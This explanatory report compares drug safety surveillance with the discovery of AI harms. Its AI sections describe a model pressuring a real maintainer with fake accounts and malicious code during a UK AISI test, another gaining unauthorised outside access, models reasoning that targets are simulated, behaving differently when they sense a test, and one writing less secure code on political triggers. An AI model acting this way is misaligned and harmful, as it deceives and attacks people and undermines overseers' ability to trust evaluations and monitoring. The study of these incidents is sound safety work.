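The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase about who the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". The researchers sent each task five times in each of 121 wordings, which gave 30,250 replies per model. Another language model graded the code. On 85 replies that a person had also graded, it was 91% accurate at identifying insecure code.

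DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure programs 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own. Each version of the wording produced 250 replies, so 27.2% means 68 insecure programs, when we would expect 47 or 48. Chance would produce a gap that large about three times in 100, so with 121 versions a few such gaps would appear even if the model had no bias. The results are more persuasive because the effects involved subjects the researchers had reason to suspect. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, far too often to be chance, while Western models almost always complied.

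A programmer would have been very unlikely to notice the increase in insecure code. About 19% of the model's programs were insecure anyway, and someone building a website for a Tibetan charity would not usually request the same site for a football club to compare. A tester needs about 410 programs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. CrowdStrike could generate that many at any time, so there was no onset delay and no need to wait for cases to accumulate.

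Even so, the full report came out on 20 November 2025, ten months after the model's release. The finding was first publicised about eight months after release, and OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded it on 17 September. Most of that time probably passed before anyone thought of the right comparison. Journalists had asked DeepSeek-R1 about Chinese politics within days of its release, but few people would expect politics to affect the security of a payment system. CrowdStrike observes that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, and that other models may react to words nobody has thought of testing.

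CrowdStrike does not know the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training on one subject has unintended bad effects on unrelated behaviour. The model might have learned to associate certain names with something bad, and so written worse code when they appeared. Alternatively, the training data may have contained fewer good examples of software connected with those places. Retraining the model without the political material would help distinguish these explanations, but only someone with DeepSeek's data could do that.

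A smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed a similar bias, often a stronger one. The smaller model was built on Llama, an American model, so the bias probably came from R1's answers.

### An attack during a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a disposition it had not been looking for. It was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, attacked a real software project instead. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

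The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but Mythos 5 behaved similarly in some runs without that mistake. It took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in 1 of 35.

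The attacks began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July because a security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But nobody was monitoring the models' actions as they happened, so discovery might have taken longer if Mythos 5 had not used Tor.

Anthropic took much longer to find a similar incident. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed it because the search left out some tests with internet access. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer, though a complete record of the model's actions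 had existed for seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply made a mistake about who was real, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack with different information and no internet connection.

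On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 had written before submitting the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was an outsider and that the attack would affect real people. Another AI model simulated the responses to whatever Mythos 5 did next. Separately, the researchers gave Mythos 5 the same summary and asked it directly about the attack.

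With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack these people, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

A mistaken belief that the maintainer was fictional does not explain the attack well. Mythos 5 continued even when given the same information that led it to answer a direct question correctly. The drop from 25 runs to 3 shows that it could change course, but a prohibition had far more effect than facts about who would be harmed. The researchers added the 16 clarifications in random groups of increasing size, so the results do not show how much each one mattered.

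Alternatively, the model may have been following Mythos 5's own ranked plan for the attack, which was still in the edited summary, without reconsidering it. A model has to think about harm when it answers a question, but it may not when it is in the middle of a task. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

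Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The longer an attack lasted, the more often Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated, even though in 18 of 25 runs another model judged that the new information suggested the maintainer was real.

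Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task. However, they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect. The replays make it unlikely that ignorance caused the attack, but they don't establish the actual cause.

### Anthropic's assessment and the other models

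Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated the same incident and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In an earlier incident, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated. Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed that earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

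Based on its own tests before the release, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. AISI found a much bigger difference when it built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
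|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its reasoning before the exercise ended, so its true rate may be higher. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly stopped when it could not find a workable attack, and a more capable model with the same disposition might succeed.

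### Models that recognise a test

The newest Claude models may have scored low because better training made them less inclined to attack, or because they realised that someone was checking their conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. AISI says its data cannot separate the two.

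In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its conduct. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. Newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often in their reasoning. In the replays of the July attack, models that raised it generally stopped attacking. This is strong evidence that recognising a test goes with better behaviour, though thinking harder about its situation might lead a model to do both.

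Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results it received were made up. A model may attack more freely if it concludes that nothing is real, so Astra's 32% attack rate might overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models.

However, a model's behaviour can still be harmful when it states that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made such statements while attacking a real person. OpenAI has found signs that its models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

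Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because a model, unlike a tablet, may act differently when it recognises a trial. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed none. That is reassuring only if the models would have behaved the same way in ordinary work. The number of runs matters too. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, but even if it never recognised a test, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

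### The four dates

| Date | DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Possibly January 2025, from reports of political bias in its answers | 28 July 2026, from AISI's security alarm |
| Sufficient evidence | By mid-September 2025, from CrowdStrike's tests | Within days, from AISI's review of all 122 runs |
| Public proof | September to November 2025 | 4 August 2026 for the attacks, with the replays following on 23 October |
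| Withdrawal or restriction | No recall possible for copies that people had already downloaded | AISI stopped its tests on 28 July, and later Claude models attacked less often |

The discovery lag was eight to ten months for DeepSeek-R1 and five to nine weeks for Mythos 5, counting from its June release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that AISI found a similar disposition in GPT-6 Astra before its public release. By then the testers knew from the July attack what to look for.

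## Watching products after sale: drug surveillance and AI incident reporting

Several of the discoveries described so far depended on luck. One Sydney obstetrician had both prescribed thalidomide and delivered the babies, and one mother in Boston happened to mention a drug she had taken 20 years earlier. Post-market surveillance is meant to make discovery depend less on luck. Drug regulators have expanded it since thalidomide, and researchers have measured how well it works. Reporting duties for AI developers are much newer and cover sudden disasters better than slow, scattered injuries.

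### Voluntary reports

The simplest method is to ask doctors and patients to report any side effect they suspect. The FDA was receiving more than 400,000 such reports a year by the time the Institute of Medicine published *Emerging Safety Science* (2008), a summary of a workshop on drug safety. The method's great strength is that a report can describe any harm, including one that nobody has thought to look for.

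Most drug side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers counted side effects intensively and checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% had not. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. Regulators cannot correct for this by multiplying reports by a fixed number, because the under-reporting rate varies too much. It ranged from 82% to 98% in the middle half of the studies, so ten reports could represent anywhere from about 56 to 500 reactions.

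Doctors underreport side effects partly because reporting takes effort. In one experiment described by the Institute of Medicine, software prompted doctors to consider whether an unexpected diagnosis after a vaccination might be a side effect, and reports rose five- or sixfold. The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet* describes 26 clinicians who had reported nothing in the previous year but filed 217 reports in five months once they could send them directly from a patient's electronic chart. Easier forms do not help, however, when doctors do not suspect the drug, as with most heart attacks among Vioxx users.

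### Screening for unusual pairs

Voluntary reports do not show how many people took a drug or how many fell ill, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from them. Instead, they look for drugs and harms that appear together unusually often in the reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. The invented figures below show how it works.

| | Reports of stroke | Reports of other harms | Stroke as a share of reports |
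|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 470 | 6% |
| All other drugs | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2% |

If strokes make up three times as large a share of the reports for drug X as for other drugs, someone should investigate, but the drug does not necessarily triple the risk of a stroke. Its users may be older than average, or a news story may have prompted doctors to report strokes.

Chance also makes many pairs of drugs and adverse events look more common than expected. The Institute of Medicine describes a million pairs, each with an expected count of 0.00001 reports. About ten would have one report by chance, and each would appear to be 100,000 times as common as expected. Analysts therefore adjust the ratio of reported to expected counts towards the average when it is based on very few reports. A ratio of 3,000 based on a single report might shrink to 2 or 3, while a ratio based on several hundred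 reports would hardly change.

The FDA's database held about three million reports and some 300,000 names for drugs, including brand names and misspellings. A contractor spent years reducing the names to about 3,000 ingredients, mostly by hand. Without this work, reports about one drug may be scattered under several names, as with thalidomide. About a tenth of the reports were also duplicates, which can make a single case look like a cluster.

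Screening works best for harms that are rare without the drug. One success involved a rare heart rhythm disturbance in people taking cisapride, a stomach drug, and the antibiotic erythromycin. The adjusted ratio was about 20 for each drug alone and nearly 230 for the two together. Common harms are harder to find, partly because screening compares each drug with the others. If several of the others also cause the harm, the ratio for the drug being screened falls.

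### How long the discoveries take

Lasser and colleagues examined 548 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. NEJM Clinician reports that 45 later acquired a black-box warning, the most serious kind, and 16 left the market. Five did both, for a total of 56 drugs, or about 10%. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of the drug's introduction. Half of the warnings came within seven years, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. That review also cites the study's estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of a black-box warning or withdrawal over 25 years. The estimate is about double the observed 10% because many of the 548 drugs had been on sale for only a few years when the study ended.

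Downing and colleagues (2017) studied drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that about a third had a significant safety event, at a median of 4.2 years after approval. They counted public safety alerts as well as black-box warnings and withdrawals, which partly explains the higher share.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* gives a newer estimate, based on 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 69% had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of the actions were ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, and only six drugs acquired a black-box warning and two left the market for safety reasons. The shorter median does not show that surveillance has become twice as fast, because there is more left to learn after sale about drugs approved on early evidence.

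*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 26.7 new black-box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law that sped up approval, compared with 21.2 per 100 drugs approved before it. The increase could mean that the drugs were more dangerous or that regulators were better at finding the dangers.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured the intervals for drugs that at least one country withdrew.

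| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(The first two medians need not add up to the third.) The newer drugs seem to do much better, but some of the improvement comes from how the study selected them. The last withdrawal it found was in 2013, so a drug launched in 1953 had 60 years to be withdrawn and enter the study. A drug launched in 2003 could enter only if its harm was discovered and led to withdrawal within about ten years. The study therefore misses harms in recent drugs that take longer to discover.

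Onakpoya and colleagues also found no sign that drugs with early reports of harm were withdrawn sooner after those reports. Of the drugs they studied, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which a doctor can gather from a few striking cases. A drug that slightly raised the risk of a common disease would be much less likely to appear in a study of withdrawn drugs, because it might still be on sale.

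### Counting the users as well as the injured

Registries and health records provide some of what voluntary reports lack. A registry tries to record everyone with a particular disease or exposure, as Herbst and Scully's did for clear-cell cancer. It brings rare cases together, but somebody has to choose what to record. Insurance records show which medicines a defined group of people received and which illnesses they were treated for, so analysts can compare the rate of an illness among people who received a medicine with the rate among those who didn't.

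In 2005 and 2006, doctors reported 15 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, within six weeks of vaccination with a new meningitis vaccine. About six million people had received it. The Institute of Medicine gives the background rate as one or two cases per 100,000 people a year, so a group that size would have about 7 to 14 cases in any six weeks without the vaccine. The 15 reports could therefore be close to normal, or the true number could be much higher because doctors had not reported every case.

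Researchers checked the records of health plans with seven million members, but those members had received only about 100,000 doses. None of the recipients had developed the syndrome. The expected number of cases was only 0.1 to 0.2, so even a fivefold increase in risk would probably have produced one case or none. Four other plans with 40 million members then began a joint study.

Records can also produce false alarms. In one case, gastrointestinal bleeding seemed to have become more common after a new vaccine. After a long investigation, researchers found that doctors had begun to use certain diagnostic codes more often.

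### Testing the method on Vioxx

Brown and colleagues tested continuous monitoring in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) by replaying old records from nine American health plans in the order they had accumulated. Five of their seven tests concerned known harms, including heart attacks from rofecoxib, the drug in Vioxx. The other two paired a drug with a harm it was not thought to cause.

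Because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, the researchers used a method that allows for them, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. In its simplest form, it compares the number of cases observed, n, with the number expected if the drug is harmless, e. When n is greater than e, the score is:

n × ln(n/e) − (n − e)

Suppose there are three heart attacks when one is expected. The score is 3 × ln(3) − 2, or about 1.3. If there are 28 when 16 are expected (the 16 is invented for illustration), the score rises to about 3.7 even though the ratio is lower, because the evidence is stronger. A score above a threshold triggers an alarm, and the analysts set the threshold high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole period below 5%.

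For rofecoxib, the alarm came after 28 heart attacks, which took 34 months to accumulate among about seven million plan members. The expected number of heart attacks was based on patients taking naproxen. Richard Platt, who presented the result at the Institute of Medicine's workshop, estimated that with 100 million people, about three months of data would have been enough. McClellan (2007), in *Fundamental Improvements in Drug Safety for the 21st Century*, cited this estimate in arguing before a US Senate committee for a national monitoring system.

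Three months is probably too optimistic for a new drug. Simple proportion gives 34 months × 7/100, or about two and a half months, but few people take a drug in its first weeks on sale. If use grew steadily from zero, total exposure would increase with the square of time, and a population 14 times as large would take about nine months to reach the total that the smaller one reached in 34. Nine months would still have been a great improvement. An alarm 34 months after Vioxx's launch in May 1999 would have come in March 2002, only a month before the FDA-approved label carried a warning about the heart.

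An FDA reviewer at the workshop raised the more serious objection that Platt already knew what to look for. With a different outcome or comparison drug, Platt might have missed the heart attacks. Analysts monitoring 100 unrelated outcomes for a harmless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms. They could require stronger evidence for each outcome, but then real harms would take longer to find. The argument that naproxen protected the heart had delayed action after the VIGOR trial, and Platt's choice of naproxen as the comparison drug would also have left room for that argument.

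The method detected four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began, and gave no alarm for the two harmless pairs. Two pairs are too few to show how often it gives false alarms, because a method that gave them for 30% of harmless pairs would still have about an even chance of getting both right.

Later studies also suggest that health records could have revealed the danger earlier, but how much earlier depends on the method. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a signal in British records after three years with a case-control study of heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. They found one after two years when they compared patients' use of Vioxx just before the event with their own earlier use. This second method removes differences between people, such as smoking habits, but it overstates the risk when use of a drug is rising, as it usually is soon after launch.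 The estimated risk was 3.9 times normal after two years and 1.8 times normal over the whole period. A Danish study they cite found a signal after a year and a half with one method and after three and a half years with another.

All these researchers knew the answer before they started. The FDA's pilot monitoring system covered 110 million people when The Scientist described it, but it had only followed up harms that somebody already suspected. Platt thought this should be the main use of such a system, and that voluntary reports would still be needed to raise suspicions.

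### Reporting rules for AI

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets more exact deadlines. The Act has separate monitoring and reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the EU began moving to postpone them until December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

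California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Public incident databases depend largely on news reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically.

| Scheme | Who reports | What counts | How fast | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code, for powerful general-purpose models | The provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious security breaches | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harms | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
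| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (postponed) | The provider | Mostly the same harms | Usually 15 days, but 10 for deaths and 2 for infrastructure | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones | Catastrophic harm, injury or death from loss of control or stolen model weights, some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, with anonymised public summaries from 2027 |
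| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Anyone, or software that collects news | Harms and near misses | No deadline | The public |

The American laws are aimed at disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would probably not cover a model that contributed to more than 50 separate suicides over a year, or one that wrote slightly less secure code for certain customers.

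The European definition is broader, because one death or serious injury is enough. But under the code, the reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and for a slow or common harm that is the hardest thing to establish. A company that believes its chatbot played no part in a user's psychosis has nothing to report. A doctor can report a mere suspicion to the FDA, whereas most of the AI rules depend on the developer's judgement about its own product.

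Public AI incident databases accept reports of suspected problems from outsiders. The OECD's monitor recorded the reports about DeepSeek's insecure code two months before CrowdStrike published its full findings. But journalists write about what is surprising or new, so a rise in reports may reflect growing interest. Analysts could in principle screen these databases for models that appear unusually often with one kind of harm, as they do with drugs, but they would need many more reports, each naming the model version.

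### What developers can see for themselves

Developers have far more data than the databases do, since they can keep records of every conversation, but those records are hard to review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

Automated systems can read more conversations, but the text may not show whether a conversation harmed anyone. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, propose watching the model instead of the user. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, chose eight model behaviours that might lead to psychological harm, including claims to be conscious or to be a substitute for human relationships, and promises to agree with the user whatever happens. A lightweight program first flags suspicious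 replies, and a language model then classifies them. On replies that a person had labelled, the combination found an average of 76% of the examples of each behaviour, and 86% of its detections were correct.

Those rates come from test conversations designed to provoke the behaviours. In ordinary use, where the behaviours are rarer, a larger share of the detections would be mistakes. In an existing collection of conversations involving delusions, the detections tended to cluster. These clusters could help reviewers find the conversations that most need attention, since a single affectionate reply may mean nothing.

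The method resembles measuring the dust in an asbestos factory instead of counting the sick workers. It is faster, and a company can act on the result without waiting for injuries. But factory inspectors could use dust measurements to judge whether a factory was safe only after they knew that dust was dangerous, and at what level. Nobody yet knows how much each of the eight behaviours contributes to illness, if at all, and an unlisted behaviour might matter more.

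Organisations that use AI models can also combine their observations. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, record consultations and write instructions for patients. In each task the model occasionally leaves out important information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Suppose ten omissions a month are normal for each task and each now has 15. Chance would produce at least 15 about 8% of the time for any one task, but it would produce at least 45 across all three less than 1% of the time. In Kellogg and colleagues' example, pooling the errors reveals that the model fails when the records it summarises are too long. They suggest that hospitals also pool their errors with each other, which would require a standard way of logging AI use.

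### The missing links, and the case for privacy

An analyst who wanted to repeat the Vioxx test for a chatbot would lack a count of exposed users, records connecting use of the model to later illness, and a comparison group of similar people who used a different model or none. Developers know how many accounts used each version of a model and for how long, but they seldom publish this, and nobody can count the people who run a model on their own computers. Pharmacies record prescriptions, but medical records include chatbot use only if a doctor asks about it or a patient mentions it.

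With all three, a large enough study would be feasible. Suppose a serious mental illness normally begins in 30 of every 100,000 people a year, and heavy use of some model raises that to 45. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 260,000 heavy users and the same number of similar people who weren't heavy users for a year. A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. The remaining difficulty would be confounding, since people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more.

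There are good reasons to limit such a system or not build it at all. People tell chatbots things they would not tell their doctors or families. A database linking those conversations to medical records would do serious harm if it leaked, and insurers, employers and the police would be tempted to use it. Some users might stop asking for help if they knew someone was watching for signs of illness. Others might move to services with fewer safeguards, a risk that Akpinar and colleagues also see in heavy-handed blocking of harmful content. Their method is less intrusive because it judges only the model's replies, although a reply can reveal a lot about the user's message.

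Drug surveillance offers a partial solution. In the network that Platt described, each health plan keeps its own records. Researchers send every plan a program, and the plans run it and return only the totals, so most of the analysis needs no names. This works because a health plan already has records of both what a patient took and what happened afterwards. With chatbots, one company has the record of use and another organisation has the medical history, so somebody would have to match the two. Asking volunteers for permission would be the least intrusive way to match them, but people who volunteer may differ from those who do not.

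### Liability for slow injuries

Lawsuits can also reveal harms, as they did with Merck's unpublished data, but only if injured people can still sue when they discover the cause. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability on manufacturers and expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, so much of the dispute in the American cases against OpenAI over whether software is a product or a service would not arise under it. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

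A claimant normally has three years to sue after they know, or have good reason to know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or within 25 years if the injury appeared too slowly for them to sue within ten.

In the older cases, 25 years would have been long enough for many DES daughters, whose cancer appeared at an average age of 19. It would have been too short for most people with mesothelioma. The patients in Newhouse and Thompson's series died an average of 37.5 years after first exposure, and the asbestos had gone on sale before they were exposed.

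Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The presumption may not help if a product only slightly raises the risk of a common illness, because any particular user's illness probably had another cause.

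A company may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although EU countries can restrict that defence. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after sale, the relevant knowledge includes what emerges while it has control. A developer that continues to run and update its chatbot therefore could not rely only on what was known at launch.

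## What made some discoveries slow and others fast

OpenAI explained ChatGPT's flattery within a week of releasing the update that caused it. Proof that asbestos causes cancer came more than 75 years after the first Canadian asbestos mine opened. The table compares the main cases, and its dates column lists the first warning, sufficient evidence, public proof, and withdrawal or restriction, in that order.

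| Case | Exposure | Onset delay | Background rate | Relative risk | Who noticed | The four dates | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide and limb defects | On sale in 46 countries | About 8 months | About 1 in 400 births | About 140 | An obstetrician and a paediatrician | June 1961; November 1961; December 1961 to mid-1962; November 1961 | Accumulation of cases, over 2 years |
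| DES and clear-cell cancer | 0.5 to 5 million American pregnancies | About 19 years | About 1 in 45,000 | About 40 | A patient's mother, then doctors | Late 1960s or 1970; early 1971; April to August 1971; November 1971 | Onset delay |
| Asbestos and lung cancer | Workers and people near them | 20 to 25 years | 7 to 17 per 10,000 a year in men aged 60–64 | About 7 | Doctors, then epidemiologists | 1930s; 1943 to 1955; 1955 to 1964; 1999 in Britain | Response, at least 44 years |
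| Asbestos and mesothelioma | Workers and people near them | About 40 years | Close to zero | About 8 in London | A doctor near South African mines | 1940s to 1950s; 1960; 1960 to 1965; 1999 in Britain | Onset delay and response, about 40 years each |
| Vioxx and heart attacks | Over 80 million patients | Disputed, probably short | 1.45 per 1,000 a year in trials | About 2 | Researchers running trials | Late 1990s or 2000; end of 2000 to September 2004; September 2004; September 2004 | Attribution or response, about 4 years |
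| ChatGPT's flattery | 500 million weekly users | None | Not measured | Not measured | Users | Before 25 April 2025; 27 April; 29 April to 2 May; 28–29 April | None longer than a few days |
| ChatGPT and psychosis | About 800 million weekly users | Days or weeks in reported cases | Unknown among users | Unknown | A psychiatrist, then journalists | 2023; disputed; none yet; safeguards from August 2025 | Attribution, unfinished |
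| OpenAI's goblins | ChatGPT users | None | Low | About 2.8 | Users and staff | November 2025; March 2026; April 2026; from March 2026 | Attribution, about 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | Unknown | None | 19% of programs | About 1.4 | A security company | Possibly January 2025; September 2025; September to November 2025; no recall possible | Wait for the right test, about 8 months |
| Mythos 5's attacks | 43 test runs | None | Not measured | Not measured | A security alarm | 28 July 2026; within days; 4 August; tests stopped 28 July | Wait for a revealing test, 4 to 8 weeks |

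The relative risks come from different kinds of study, so only large differences between them mean much.

In most of the medical cases, a doctor or a patient's relative first suspected the problem from a handful of examples, which is typical of medicines. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (Venning, 1983) traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. IV* (Venning, 1983) found that the formal studies that confirmed reactions started from the illness, as case-control studies do, rather than following the drug's users. DES fits both findings, but in the case of Vioxx, randomised trials provided both the first alert and the proof.

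### How many users a discovery needs

If a product adds a risk r of a signature harm for each person exposed, about k/r people must be exposed to produce k cases. DES caused cancer in about one exposed daughter in 1,000, so the eight patients in the first study correspond to 8 ÷ 0.001 = 8,000 exposed daughters. In the 1960s, by Heinonen's estimate, that many were born every six to ten months. The cancers then took about 19 years to appear. At McBride's rate of 14 injured babies in 41 exposed pregnancies, thalidomide would produce eight cases in only about 23 pregnancies.

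These are averages, and chance may produce fewer cases. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drugs* (1982), a report for the US Congress, researchers must observe 3/r people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case, where r is the risk. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, that is 3,000 people. To be equally sure of seeing at least eight cases, they would need about 13,000.

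When a harm is already common, the extra cases caused by a product have to stand out from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose n people use a product for a year and the annual background rate is b. If the product is harmless, we expect nb cases, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about √(nb). To be significant at the usual 5% level, the excess must be at least about 1.96√(nb).

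If the product adds a risk of r, the expected excess is nr. For an 80% chance of a significant result, nr must exceed the 5% threshold by 0.84 times the chance variation in the new, higher number of cases, which is √(n(b + r)). Solving for n gives:

n = (1.96√b + 0.84√(b + r))² / r²

In the Vioxx trials, the comparison groups typically had 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, and the relative risk was about 2.3. So b is 0.00145, b + r is about 0.00334 and r is about 0.00189. The formula gives roughly 4,300 patient-years, in which we would expect 14 heart attacks instead of six.

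American pharmacies dispensed 106.7 million prescriptions for Vioxx. If each lasted a month, patients accumulated 4,300 patient-years of use about every day, averaged over the drug's five years on sale. A shortage of users therefore did not delay the discovery. European records support this. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that seven databases recorded about 5,600 patient-years of Vioxx use in 2000, and that a later search of them found a strong association with heart attacks in the data by the third quarter of that year.

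The formula applies when analysts already know the background rate. If they have to estimate it from a control group, chance affects that group's count too. With a control group of equal size, the Vioxx comparison would need about 10,600 patient-years in each group, which is still less than three days of average American use. The Office of Technology Assessment shows that a larger control group reduces the number of drug users needed. If the control group is five times the size of the group taking the drug, that number is only about a fifth higher than if the background rate were known.

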